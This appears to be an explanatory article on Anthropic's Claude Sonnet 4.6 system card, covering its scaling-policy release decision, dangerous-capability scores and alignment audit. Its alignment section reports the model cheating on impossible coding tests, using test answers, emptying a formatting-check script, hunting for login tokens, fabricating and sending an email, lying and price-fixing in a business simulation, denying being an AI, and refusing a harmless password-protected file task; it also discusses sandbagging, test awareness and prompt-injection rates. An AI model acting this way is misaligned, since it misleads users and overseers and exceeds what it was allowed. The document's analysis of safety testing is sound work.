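# Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026)

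## What is the Sonnet 4.6 system card, and what did it have to decide?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. Sonnet is the mid-priced model in Anthropic's Claude family, and Opus is the flagship. Alongside Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published a system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model's capabilities and safety and explains why it released the model. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) itself. Outside organisations ran the rest, including Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and Andon Labs, which has models run simulated businesses. Anthropic revised the card on 6 March 2026 to correct two scores on a web-search benchmark, but did not change the release reasoning or the main table of scores.

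The revised card has 135 pages and opens with the model's training and the release decision. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025 (the date for the older Sonnet 4.5 was July 2025), along with data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. It tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model from different points in training. One was a "helpful-only" version without the usual harmlessness training, included because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic generally counts the highest score from any snapshot.

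The capabilities part comes next and is the longest, at almost 40 pages. It covers software engineering, mathematics, finance, long documents, web search and the life sciences. For the first time, it also includes tests of how much less accurate the model is in languages with little training data than in English.

The safeguards section covers whether the model refuses requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, whether it mistakenly refuses harmless ones, and how it handles politics, child safety and suicide. On suicide and self-harm, the model scored better than recent models in automated tests, but specialists who read the transcripts found problems that the scoring had missed. In some long conversations, the model delayed or left out referrals to crisis services, or offered itself as an alternative to a helpline. In response, Anthropic changed the standing instructions on its own chat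 site, claude.ai. Developers who build on the model directly have to add such instructions themselves.

The alignment assessment comes next, with 28 pages on whether the model deceives, sabotages, helps with misuse or pursues its own goals, and a few pages at the end on its possible welfare. The agentic safety section covers the model's work on a computer or in a codebase. Much of it is about prompt injection, where an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material the model reads during a task. In computer use with extended thinking, Gray Swan's attack tool achieved 42.9% of its goals against Sonnet 4.6 when given 200 attempts at each, compared with 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 92.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic writes that extra safeguards made the model even more robust, but in this one setting the attack tool's success rate rose to 50.0% with them. The percentages in this test all fit a set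 of 14 goals, so the tool probably achieved just one more goal.

The last substantial part, before an appendix of further plots, covers the tests for weapons, autonomous AI research and cyberattacks. Anthropic had to decide which set of safeguards the model needed before release, and the weapons and AI research tests bear most directly on that decision.

### The policy in force

Anthropic makes that decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which bases the safeguards a model needs on the dangerous capabilities it shows. Version 2.2, in effect since 14 May 2025, applied when Sonnet 4.6 came out. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 a week later, on 24 February 2026.

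Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a Deployment Standard to guard against misuse and a Security Standard to guard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL-2, the baseline, includes harmlessness training, usage policy enforcement, publishing "model cards" such as this one, and security that stops most opportunistic attackers. Under the stricter ASL-3, the deployed model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the weights must be safe from most criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, though not from a state programme that singles out Anthropic.

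A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 has four:

- **CBRN-3** is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires both ASL-3 standards.
- **CBRN-4** is the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, whose contents it had not yet specified.
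- **AI R&D-4** is the ability to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. It requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them.
- **AI R&D-5** is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems scale up. It requires at least the ASL-4 Security Standard.

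Cyberattacks have no threshold in this version, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk.

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 are rule-out evaluations, which are easier than the threshold itself. A low score therefore shows that the model has not reached the threshold, while a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar, and passing one counts as positive evidence of a dangerous ability, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, still judge the evidence as a whole. A set of virology tasks in the same card serves both purposes. A score below 50% rules out the concern, a score above 80% points to a need for ASL-3, and anything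 between the two calls for further evaluation.

How much testing a model gets depends on a prior comparison. In a preliminary assessment Anthropic asks whether the new model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic gives two criteria, and meeting either is enough:

1. The model does notably better on automated tests in risky domains, which the policy defines as a fourfold or greater increase in Effective Compute. A fourfold increase means that the model improves on the older one by as much as if Anthropic had trained the older one with four times the computing power.
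2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods for drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated.

The policy describes how to measure Effective Compute as an open research question. A model that meets neither criterion needs no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer may still order a comprehensive assessment.

A comprehensive assessment takes much more work. Anthropic has to identify the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the necessary skills. The tests have to try hard to draw out those skills, assuming that an attacker might remove the model's safety training. Anthropic also has to forecast how scores will rise before the next round of testing. The findings go into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decide to deploy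 the model, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the report before the release.

Sonnet 4.6 went through the preliminary procedure. Anthropic reasoned that the model was not notably more capable because it generally scored below Opus 4.6. Its explanation relies on these score comparisons and gives no Effective Compute figure. Anthropic ran automated tests for the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, concluded that the model had reached neither CBRN-4 nor AI R&D-4, and released it under ASL-3, as it had released Opus 4.6.

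### From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6

The conclusion about the two upper thresholds had become harder to reach over the preceding five months. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it wrote that it could confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities in every domain. When it released Opus 4.5 that November, it wrote that confident rule-outs were "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was nearing or passing the top of the rule-out tests.

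Anthropic responded by committing, at the launch of Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, according to its log of policy updates. Such a report assesses the risk that a model with misaligned goals will work against the people who use or oversee it. The affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would require covers the same risk. Anthropic released its flagship, Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026 and the model's Sabotage Risk Report on 10 February. Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February, and its system card refers throughout to this recent and fuller assessment of a similar model.

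### How close the model came to the flagship

Much of the argument for releasing Sonnet 4.6 depends on its comparison with Opus 4.6. Anthropic published these scores in February 2026, and newer models have since done better.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 79.6% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 72.5% | 72.7% | 61.4% |
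| GDPval-AA (professional work, rating) | 1633 | 1606 | 1276 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 58.3% | 68.8% | 13.6% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. All three models score within four points of each other, so the test hardly separates them. (The card gives the number of trials behind Sonnet 4.6's average as 25 in one place and 10 in another.) OSWorld-Verified requires the model to edit documents, browse the web and manage files on a live computer with mouse and keyboard. Sonnet 4.6 scored eleven points higher than its predecessor on this test and almost as high as the flagship.

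GDPval-AA comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Blind comparisons between pairs of outputs give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If the usual Elo formula applies, Sonnet 4.6's 27-point lead over Opus 4.6 means its work would win about 54% of direct comparisons. It would win about 89% against Sonnet 4.5.

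Opus 4.6, the flagship, kept a clear lead over Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a hidden rule from two or three examples, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where it scored 40.0% to Sonnet 4.6's 33.2% without tools. In texts of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), Opus 4.6 was better at finding the right passage among similar ones, but Sonnet 4.6 was far better at tracing connections through a network, scoring 68.4 to Opus 4.6's 41.2. In a simulated year of running a vending-machine business, Sonnet 4.6 ended with about 90% of Opus 4.6's balance, and its runs cost $265 on average, compared with $682 for Opus 4.6.

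One of the closest results was in cybersecurity, where the potential for harm is obvious. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software from a short description. Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, compared with 29.8% for Sonnet 4.5. The phrase "generally below" fits the scores overall, but the gap was often small, and Sonnet 4.6 sometimes scored higher.

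### Why Anthropic tested it less

Anthropic ran broadly the same evaluations as for Opus 4.6, but in "somewhat less detail", because it considered Sonnet 4.6 "not a frontier model", meaning one that does not broadly advance the industry's state of the art. Sonnet 4.6's somewhat weaker capabilities meant a lower risk of extreme failures, and because its training was similar to that of Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected similar behaviour. The company could not arrange an in-depth outside alignment assessment, partly because either it or the potential assessors prioritised frontier models. It judged that the effort would do more good in preparing for future models.

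The argument is reasonable for capabilities, where the two models' scores can be compared directly. It is weaker for alignment, because an alignment assessment is partly meant to check whether similar training produced similar behaviour.

Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports only for frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so the label also affected whether Sonnet 4.6 needed one. Sonnet 4.6 easily beat Opus 4.5's scores on computer use (66.3%), professional work (1416) and abstract puzzles (37.6%), but fell slightly short of its score on SWE-bench Verified (80.9%). Whether that counts as clearly exceeding Opus 4.5 is debatable. Anthropic treated a full report as unnecessary and wrote a short analysis of how the arguments for Opus 4.6 applied to Sonnet 4.6.

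The table below compares the scope of the three assessments. A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Interpretability work examines a model's internal computations as well as its answers. The entries for Opus 4.6 are based on what Anthropic says about that assessment in the Sonnet 4.6 card, which isn't enough to settle two of the points.

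| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human uplift trials | No | Not stated | No |
| Interpretability work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside alignment assessment | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | None in depth; some evidence from Andon Labs |
| Government testing before release | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No |

Sonnet 4.5 got interpretability work and outside alignment testing, but Sonnet 4.6 did not. This is probably because of how each model compared with the Opus model of its time. Sonnet 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.1, then the flagship, on many evaluations, whereas Sonnet 4.6 was released soon after a stronger Opus model. The policy category doesn't explain the difference, because Sonnet 4.5 also counted as less than "notably more capable", and Anthropic also left out uplift studies and red-teaming by outside experts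 for that model.

In the extra work on Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in 16.6% of its scenarios an early snapshot remarked unprompted that it was being tested, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw no strategic deception but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested to see how its behaviour changed. Anthropic had no such experiment for Sonnet 4.6. It judged that awareness of testing had not substantially undermined its key safety findings, based on the deeper assessments of Opus 4.6 and a review of early real-world use.

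## Why did Anthropic release the model under ASL-3, and does the evidence support it?

Anthropic justifies ASL-3 by comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6, which it had already judged to be below both the AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 thresholds. Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on most of the automated tests for dangerous capabilities, though Anthropic writes "the majority" of tests in one place and omits that qualification in another. Anthropic therefore concluded that Sonnet 4.6 needed the same safeguards as Opus 4.6.

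The scores broadly support the comparison with Opus 4.6, although several of Anthropic's summary statements don't match them. But the comparison can only show that Sonnet 4.6 is about as safe as Opus 4.6, so the case for releasing it under ASL-3 depends on whether the earlier judgement about Opus 4.6 was right.

### How Anthropic judged Opus 4.6

Automated tests could not determine whether Opus 4.6 had crossed either threshold, because the model passed so many of them that they no longer ruled much out. This problem is known as saturation. For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied mainly on studies with human experts instead.

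In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours on a creative biology task. Those who could use the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a virology trial, experts working with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning sign. It had recently lowered that threshold from 4.5, which makes a warning less likely, but 6.6 is well above both. Experts working with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, though they had four days for the task, one more than the Opus 4.6 group.

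More than a dozen specialists also probed Opus 4.6 for ways it could help someone cause large-scale biological harm. They found it useful for summarising literature and brainstorming, but not consistently capable of original ideas. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model for a week, but Anthropic did not report the results. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like, partly because restricted access to information limited its understanding of the state programmes it was worried about.

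For AI R&D-4, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to the software around it, would have a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers and reports that all of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16. Records of staff using the model supported this result, showing that Opus 4.6 had failed at many real tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Even so, Anthropic called its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 more tenuous than for any earlier model.

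Sonnet 4.6 had no human trials, expert probing or staff survey. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.6 using only automated tests, many of which it had just described as saturated. A test that is too easy to rule out a dangerous ability can still show that one model is weaker than another. But when both models score near the top, a tie is little evidence of which is more dangerous.

### The biology results

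All the CBRN tests that Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.6 are about biology. For chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, it refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card, where it explains that it runs no tests of its own. It monitors use of its models for chemical risks and works in partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological ones, but does not publish the results.

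In the table below, the ASL-3 tests look for the abilities that make ASL-3 necessary, and the ASL-4 tests look for signs of CBRN-4.

| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 (ASL-3) | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Virology task 2 (ASL-3) | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Virology questions with images (ASL-3) | 0.221 | 0.397 | 0.483 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
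| DNA screening (ASL-3) | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Not stated |
| Creative biology (ASL-4) | None set | 0.593 | 0.603 | 0.524 | 0.506 |
| Short-horizon computational biology (ASL-4) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Fewer than 6 | Fewer than 6 |

Anthropic incorrectly wrote in its summary that Sonnet 4.6 performed below earlier models in "all CBRN evaluations". Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 on virology task 1, beat both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on creative biology, and tied with Sonnet 4.5 on the virology questions with images.

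Anthropic also wrote that Sonnet 4.6 had passed the thresholds on all three kinds of ASL-3 test, counting the two virology tasks as one. But the model succeeded on only 3 of 10 items in the DNA screening test, and Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 did not pass with 5.

Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 did not cross the threshold in computational biology, but also reported that it crossed the thresholds on three of the six tasks. Anthropic probably required the model to pass all six, as it did for Opus 4.6, in which case both statements are true.

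Anthropic was going to apply ASL-3 anyway, so a slightly higher virology score or an overstated DNA screening result doesn't change that decision. Only the last two tests in the table directly address whether Sonnet 4.6 needed more than ASL-3. It scored below Opus 4.6 on both. The gap in creative biology was tiny, and Anthropic considers that test weak evidence because nobody knows what score should cause concern. The main evidence that Sonnet 4.6 is less capable than Opus 4.6 in this area is therefore the computational biology test, where the gap was large. That is enough to show that Sonnet 4.6 probably isn't more dangerous than Opus 4.6, but it would be weak evidence for ruling out CBRN-4 without the human trials of Opus 4.6.

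### AI research and the "gray zone"

Under the RSP, Anthropic may rule out both AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 if a model cannot yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic measures this with its easiest test of AI research ability, a set of 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified that would each take a person more than an hour. Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 of them on average, slightly more than Opus 4.6 (21.24) and less than one problem below the threshold of 22.5. Anthropic also ran six harder tests, designed for AI R&D-4, rather than rely on this narrow margin.

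| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels (low-level code that does a model's calculations) | 100× | 222.5× | 190× |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.70 | 5.86 |
| Improving a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Training a four-legged robot in simulation | 12 | 18.72 | 20.96 |
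| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 67.3% | 65.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 exceeded four of the six thresholds. Its kernel result was better than the 200× speedup that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of expert work. Two forecasting runs also appeared to beat the threshold, but Anthropic discounted them after a review of the transcripts showed that the model had used the test answers.

Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly better figure than Opus 4.6 on three of these six tests, although Anthropic wrote in its summary that Sonnet 4.6 was below or equal to Opus 4.6 on them, "confirming" that its capabilities were no higher. In forecasting, Sonnet 4.6's best run was better than Opus 4.6's, but its runs overall were slightly worse. A fairer summary would be that Sonnet 4.6 is roughly level with Opus 4.6 on some of these skills and clearly behind on others.

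The kernel comparison is also incomplete. Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), well above the 300× that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports only a run with the standard scaffold, where it did slightly better than Opus 4.6, so people outside the company can't tell how much a better scaffold would improve its result.

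Anthropic does not think Sonnet 4.6 has reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it describes itself as in a "gray zone" where it cannot cleanly rule this out and does not know how far away the threshold is. It had used the same words about Opus 4.6. It argues that Sonnet 4.6 would lack a real researcher's broad, sustained problem-solving skills, but accepts that a model with a very good scaffold might be close.

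Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic applied the two measures for AI R&D-4, which were already largely in place. The ASL-3 Security Standard already covered both models, and the Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6 served as the affirmative case. This is a sensible use of the policy's rule for thresholds that Anthropic can't rule out. It also means that a wrong answer about AI R&D-4 would not have changed the safeguards much, so the quality of the sabotage case matters more than the test scores.

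### Cyberattacks

The cyber results had no formal role in the decision, because the policy sets no threshold for them. Anthropic describes 58 security challenges but reports results for 49, of which Sonnet 4.6 solved 45. It rates the model as comparable to Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, leaving out three for practical reasons. Sonnet 4.6 solved 90% of them on an average attempt, compared with 93% for Opus 4.6, and solved each one at least once in 30 attempts.

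Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are therefore almost useless for tracking further progress, and says it is investing in harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse. The policy has no cyber threshold, but if it had one, these results could not have shown that Sonnet 4.6 was below it.

### Sabotage

In its Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". Its short analysis of Sonnet 4.6 gives three reasons why the same arguments apply:

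- **Capability.** Sonnet 4.6 is generally less capable than Opus 4.6, so it should be less able to carry out sabotage.
- **Alignment.** Anthropic trained the two models in similar ways and found similar behaviour. It tested Sonnet 4.6 less extensively, but believes it can be about as confident.
- **Monitoring and security.** Anthropic uses the same measures for both models, so Sonnet 4.6 should have no more opportunity to do harm.

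The point about monitoring readily applies to Sonnet 4.6 as well. The point about capability has some direct support, since Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test of sabotage ability. The point about alignment is the weakest, because Anthropic claims similar confidence with less evidence.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found the same main weakness. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and disagreed mainly about how well the alignment tests could detect problems. It thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved differently because it recognised some of the tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Sonnet 4.6 had a lighter assessment than Opus 4.6, so its tests could have missed problems too.

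In its full review, published on 12 March, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had less of this evidence when it released Sonnet 4.6, because Opus 4.6 had been out for only twelve days.

### Could the model have hidden its abilities?

Every comparison so far assumes that a low score means low ability. That would be false if the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills), perhaps to avoid stricter safeguards.

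To check for sandbagging, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, covering several snapshots of Sonnet 4.6. It had Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpful answers, or any sign that Sonnet 4.6 was considering them. A researcher then read Sonnet 4.5's assessment of every transcript it had flagged as possible sandbagging or otherwise concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

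Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to fade during training. For about 75 tasks, it compared earlier snapshots of the model with later ones and flagged any task where a fairly weak result from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly strong result from a later one (the 70th percentile). It flagged five tasks, and believes harmless changes, such as different prompts, explain all of them.

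Anthropic admits that these checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. It thinks this is unlikely for now, because a model that sandbagged consistently would probably reveal its intentions at some point. The comparison of snapshots would also miss a model that had held back from the earliest snapshot onwards, because its scores would never have dropped.

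The tests of Opus 4.6 had a related weakness, because Anthropic used the model itself to fix problems in the software that ran them, sometimes under time pressure. A misaligned model could have used those fixes to influence its own results. Anthropic disclosed this and judged the risk insignificant because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

### The right decision from a failing process?

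Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4.6 relies on its judgement of Opus 4.6, so objections to that judgement apply here too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. But he thinks the process behind the decision is "breaking down" and won't reliably give the right answer for a more capable model. As he sees it, when a model scores too high for the tests to rule out a danger, Anthropic turns to surveys, and its leaders then decide based on general impressions.

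Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism is of the staff survey. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have answered no, yet a 40% chance is far too high to rule the ability out. If all 16 respondents had thought this, the result would still have been 0 out of 16. Mowshowitz argues that even a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold. The policy's test is less strict, since it is whether a model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold. But a survey that only separates chances above and below 50% doesn't show that a model is unlikely to reach one. Mowshowitz also wonders whether the five people Anthropic contacted felt reminded how important it was not to say yes.

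On biology, he finds it suspicious that Opus 4.6 improved on automated tests such as creative biology but did no better than Opus 4.5 in the human trials. Anthropic notes that the shorter time allowed in the virology trial may explain part of this. He is also unimpressed by the outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early snapshot, and Apollo Research had too little time for a formal assessment. Sonnet 4.6 had even less outside testing.

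Mowshowitz still accepts the automated results as reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 was close to AI R&D-4 but had not reached it, since the model was only slightly above some thresholds and still below others. The same interpretation fits Sonnet 4.6's results.

Anthropic agrees with much of the diagnosis. In both cards it repeats its earlier warning that it is becoming harder to confidently rule out the capability thresholds, and adds that parts of AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 are themselves uncertain or need better measurement. It expects to rely more on expert judgement in future. For AI research, it promised sabotage reports so that its compliance with the policy would not depend on difficult, subjective assessments of a model's capabilities. That largely answers the objection to the survey, because the AI R&D-4 safeguards were in place regardless of what the staff said.

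Anthropic had no such fallback for biology. It described its work on how state programmes might use a model as "still preliminary", which Mowshowitz calls unacceptable and close to a violation of the policy. If Anthropic had not been able to rule out CBRN-4 for either model, it would have had to apply ASL-4 safeguards it had not yet set out in writing. Anthropic says it is prioritising better threat models, tests and safeguards in this area.

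## What did the card report about the model's alignment and welfare?

Anthropic found Sonnet 4.6 about as well aligned as Opus 4.6, and slightly better on many measures. It found no sign that the model had hidden goals or engaged in serious deception. Most of the problems arose when the model worked on tasks by itself. It sometimes took steps nobody had approved or pursued a goal ruthlessly. Anthropic also found the model more positive about its own situation than other recent models, perhaps because of new training aimed at its "mental health".

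### How the behavioral audit works

Much of the evidence comes from an automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model stages scenarios for another and scores its behavior. The investigator model starts from a short instruction about a topic of concern. According to the Opus 4.6 card, it can write the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A filter looks for investigator moves that would seem needlessly unrealistic.

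For Sonnet 4.6, the investigator was a version of Opus 4.5 without harmlessness training. It worked through about 820 instructions four times each, which made about 3,280 investigations per model. Most investigations contained many conversations. The same version of Opus 4.5 scored each investigation from 1 to 10 on traits such as deception, sycophancy and warmth, and Anthropic compared the averages across models.

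Sonnet 4.6 had the best scores of any Claude model for overall misaligned behaviour, cooperation with misuse, obedience to harmful system prompts and respect for explicit limits on its actions. It refused harmless requests less often than Sonnet 4.5, though more often than Opus 4.6. It still gave some dangerous help, mostly with drugs and explosives, when a user phrased the request in very technical language or hid it in a programming task.

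Average scores can hide how severe a model's worst behavior is. In Anthropic's example, a model that gave detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might score about the same as one that always helped sabotage a friend's birthday party. The audit is also far smaller than real use, so it will miss very rare failures. When Anthropic tried the method on models it had deliberately trained to be dangerous, the scores alone did not distinguish some of them from models that were merely unreliable, and a person had to review the results. For Sonnet 4.6, experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the targeted tests produced tens of thousands.

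Another worry is that Claude models grade each other, a practice Mowshowitz criticised in the Opus 4.6 assessment. Anthropic tested for favouritism by giving models the same kind of transcript to grade and telling them that either Claude or a competitor had written it. Opus 4.5 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is reassuring for the audit. But the test measured only the effect of the label, so a grader might still be lenient towards habits it shares with another Claude model. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used to look for sandbagging, showed clearer favouritism.

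Anthropic also ran Petri 2.0, a smaller, open-source version of the audit that allows comparisons between developers. It covers 362 investigations per model, and three models from different companies score each investigation, which reduces the risk of favouritism. Sonnet 4.6 did better on all five main measures than the models Anthropic tested from other developers, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Anthropic left out OpenAI's GPT-5.3 models because they were not yet available through OpenAI's API.

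### Cheating and over-eagerness

In one coding evaluation, Anthropic gives the model tasks that it cannot complete honestly and checks whether it cheats, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic runs the tasks once with an instruction not to cheat and once without.

| Model | Cheated, no warning | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
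| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |

Anthropic describes the results of its cheating tests as a modest improvement over Sonnet 4.5. On the impossible tasks, Sonnet 4.6 improved only without the warning. With the warning, it cheated more often than either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so the warning had less effect on it. On ordinary coding tasks that offer a chance to cheat, Anthropic caught neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Opus 4.6 cheating.

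In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 checked its work more thoroughly than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and was more careful about destructive actions such as deleting files. Anthropic calls it the strongest model on five of the six qualities tested, but the detailed results show it level with Opus 4.6 on two of those five, following instructions and adapting when an approach fails. On the sixth quality, honesty, it improved only modestly over Sonnet 4.5.

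Sonnet 4.6 behaved noticeably worse when it operated software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic gave it tasks that could not be completed as intended, to see whether it would ask for help or find a workaround. Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to take steps the user had not approved. For example, when Anthropic asked it to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes made up the email and sent it.

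A system prompt discouraging such behaviour easily reduced it in Sonnet 4.6, whereas Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 continued despite instructions not to. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore easier to control in this setting, but only if the developer knows to add the instruction.

Anthropic saw similar behaviour when its staff used early versions of the model for engineering work. When someone asked it to fetch Slack messages, the model searched the file system for login tokens and a key to decrypt cookies. In another case, it got past a code-formatting check by replacing the script with an empty one. The worst examples were milder than those from Opus 4.6, but staff had used Sonnet 4.6 less, so there had been fewer chances for serious misbehaviour to occur.

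### Does the model refuse harmful computer work?

Anthropic's two tests of harmful computer use seem to have opposite results. In the first, Anthropic gave the model 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and ran each task twice. It reports that Sonnet 4.6 refused 99.38% of the time, compared with 88.34% for Opus 4.6 and 86.08% for Sonnet 4.5. It also says the model refused all but one request, though one failure in 224 attempts would give 99.55%. The published figure would fit one failure in 161 attempts, so Anthropic may not have counted all 224.

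In the second test, a small trial, the audit's investigator built simple computer environments. In these, Sonnet 4.6 completed spreadsheet work that clearly served criminal enterprises, including organ theft and human trafficking. It would have refused the same work outside a graphical interface. It also refused a harmless request to work with a company's password-protected personnel files, even though the user had supplied the password.

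The most likely explanation is that the tasks in the first test are harmful in themselves, while filling in a spreadsheet is harmful only because of whom it helps. Mowshowitz, discussing similar results for Opus 4.6, argues that it isn't always clear whether a model is aiding a crime or is just a neutral tool, and that the right amount of help is not zero. That may excuse some borderline cases, but it doesn't explain why the same model would refuse the work in a text conversation. The 99.38% figure is therefore poor evidence about routine work for criminals, though it is good evidence about openly harmful requests.

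### When the instructions invite bad behaviour

Some of the model's worst conduct followed from instructions in the system prompt. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs runs, the model's instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits. Sonnet 4.6 lied to suppliers and in some cases started price-fixing. It was far more aggressive than Sonnet 4.5. Andon Labs found it about as aggressive as Opus 4.6, but without that model's most extreme behaviour, such as deliberately lying to customers about refunds.

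Anthropic suggests that a model may need to be aggressive to score well on this benchmark. If so, some of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is evidence of worse behaviour as well as greater capability. After similar results for Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned developers to be careful with prompts that tell the model to maximise one narrow measure of success.

Sonnet 4.6 also occasionally denied being an AI, which violates Anthropic's policy. In one scenario, the system prompt told it to play a human called Alex on a chat platform and deny being a bot. When the user asked directly, the model claimed to be a real person who liked hiking and cooking. In a similar scenario, it decided in its private reasoning to keep up the pretence, then told the user the truth. Anthropic counts the second case as harmless, but it shows that the model's reasoning does not always predict its answer.

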